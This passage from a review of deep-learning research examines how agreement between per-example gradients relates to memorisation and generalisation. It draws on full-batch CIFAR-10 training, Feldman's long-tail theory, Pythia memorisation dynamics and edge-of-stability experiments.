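Full-batch training did badly with the settings designed for SGD, but it also took only 300 steps, compared with SGD's 117,000. Training for longer and limiting the length of the gradient closed most of the difference. The final row adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient in each of many fixed blocks of 32 images. This penalty imitates an effect that theorists had derived for SGD.

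These runs still used random crops and mirror images. Without this augmentation, the full-batch ResNet-18 reached 89.17% accuracy, compared with 90.07% for SGD with newly tuned settings. With ten fixed altered copies of each image, it reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies.

Random batches are therefore unnecessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10. The bias they introduce still seems to help, because the penalty that imitates it improved accuracy. These results are consistent with the gradient account, which applies to full batches as well as small ones, but the support is indirect because Geiping and colleagues didn't measure coherence. The penalty applies to the average squared length of the block gradients, which equals the squared length of the overall gradient plus the spread between blocks. It therefore discourages large gradients in general as well as disagreement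 between blocks.

### When memorising rare examples helps

So far, memorisation has meant fitting examples in a way that doesn't help on unseen ones. In Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), an algorithm memorises an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but a model trained without the example probably wouldn't. Memorisation in this sense can improve test accuracy.

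Feldman starts by observing that many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of example. Suppose 1,000 rare kinds of image each make up one 50,000th of all images. In a training set of 50,000, about 37% of these kinds will appear exactly once. Together, the kinds that appear once account for about 0.7% of new images. A network that does not fit single examples will probably get those images wrong, while one that does may get many right. To come close to the best possible accuracy, a learner must therefore fit labels that no other training example supports.

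Stability and Feldman's memorisation both compare a network trained with an example to one trained without it. Averaged over the training set, memorisation is therefore almost the same as the gap between training and test accuracy. Fitting rare images widens this gap but can still raise test accuracy, so a larger gap doesn't always mean a worse network.

However, some isolated examples are mislabelled. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that a learner can't statistically tell a mislabelled example from a useful example of a rare kind during training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that fitting wrong labels can lower accuracy when there are many of them. Whether memorising helps therefore depends on how many rare examples there are compared with mislabelled ones.

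Feldman and Zhang later found support for the theory in image classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument by proposing that a model can combine memorised rare features to handle new cases.

For the gradient account, this means that a weak gradient direction isn't necessarily harmful. When an example's gradient agrees little with the others, training on those other examples does little to help the network fit it, but future examples might still resemble it. Methods that suppress weak directions can't distinguish the useful ones from the harmful ones, which is why RM3 failed to fit many hard photographs in addition to the wrong labels.

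### Gradient agreement in other settings

Recent studies have used gradient agreement to examine kinds of model other than convolutional networks. Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, studied autoregressive networks that simulate fluids. Each network predicts the fluid's next state from its current one, then uses that prediction as the next input. The laws of motion are the same at every moment, so if a network has learned them, training it on one moment should improve its predictions at all moments.

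To test this, Amarel and colleagues measured how much a training step on a flow's state at one time would change the loss on its state at another. In both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, the effect shrank quickly as the gap between the two times grew. Training on one flow also had almost no effect on the loss for flows that started from a different kind of initial condition. They conclude that the networks learned separate rules for different situations instead of a common law.

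This study uses the idea of gradient agreement but does not test whether agreement causes generalisation. It has no random-label comparison, and its measure differs from coherence. Before taking the dot product of two gradients, it reduces the weight of the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive, including some that many examples share. In the extreme case, where the network has more parameters than outputs and this correction is exact and computed from the same independent examples, no influence between different examples would remain. Part of the measured decay may therefore come from the measure itself.

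Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined text that language models can repeat word for word. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens (words or parts of words), produced the next 32 exactly. They compared memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data with rarer memorised ones, and compared both groups with similar sequences that the model had not memorised.

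At each saved copy of the model, the researchers simulated a training step and split its effect on a sequence into the part due to that sequence and the part due to other training text. In the billion-parameter model, the cosine between a sequence's gradient and the step it caused was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised sequences, about 0.25 for rare ones and 0.18 for the others. Steps from other text tended to undo the memorisation of frequent sequences, which may be why the model had to be trained on them repeatedly. Other text had almost no effect on rare memorised sequences.

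The last result resembles the picture in which memorised examples have gradients orthogonal to the rest. But other text also had almost no effect on the sequences that the model failed to memorise, so orthogonality doesn't identify what a model memorises. The study supports the general idea that interactions between gradients affect what a model retains, but not the link between agreement and generalisation. Memorisation was strongest in the lower layers, unlike in most of the image experiments with wrong labels. Eichin and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to images or noisy labels.

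*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a causal test. Full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the one before. During training, the largest curvature often rises to about this limit and stays there, a state known as the edge of stability.

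Kwag and colleagues trained a small dense network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to distinguish cars from trucks. They tracked four groups of 50 of these images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, images shifted far from their class, and mislabelled images. When training reached the edge of stability, they continued one copy of the network unchanged and halved the learning rate of another, which moved it away from the edge. The copy at the edge learned the shifted and mislabelled images faster, and the typical and boundary images more slowly, when the two copies were compared at equal values of learning rate times number of steps.

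The shifted images benefited because their average gradient pointed along the direction of greatest curvature. In a control experiment, the researchers shifted the images equally far but in random directions, so they no longer had a shift in common. The alignment became much weaker and most of the advantage disappeared. This is good evidence for one step of the gradient account, that examples which push the weights in a common direction gain more from training.

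It gives less support to the claim that such directions lead to generalisation. The shifted images made up only 0.5% of the training set, and training at the edge also favoured mislabelled images. With cross-entropy loss, only the mislabelled images benefited, because the network soon fitted the shifted images and their gradients shrank. This agrees with Carbonnelle's objection that a few hard examples can dominate later training.

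When the gradients of boundary images lined up with the greatest curvature, training at the edge made the network more resistant to small deliberate changes to test images near the boundary. It made the network less resistant when the gradients of the shifted images lined up instead. Kwag and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why studies of flatness disagree, but each of these comparisons comes from a single run.
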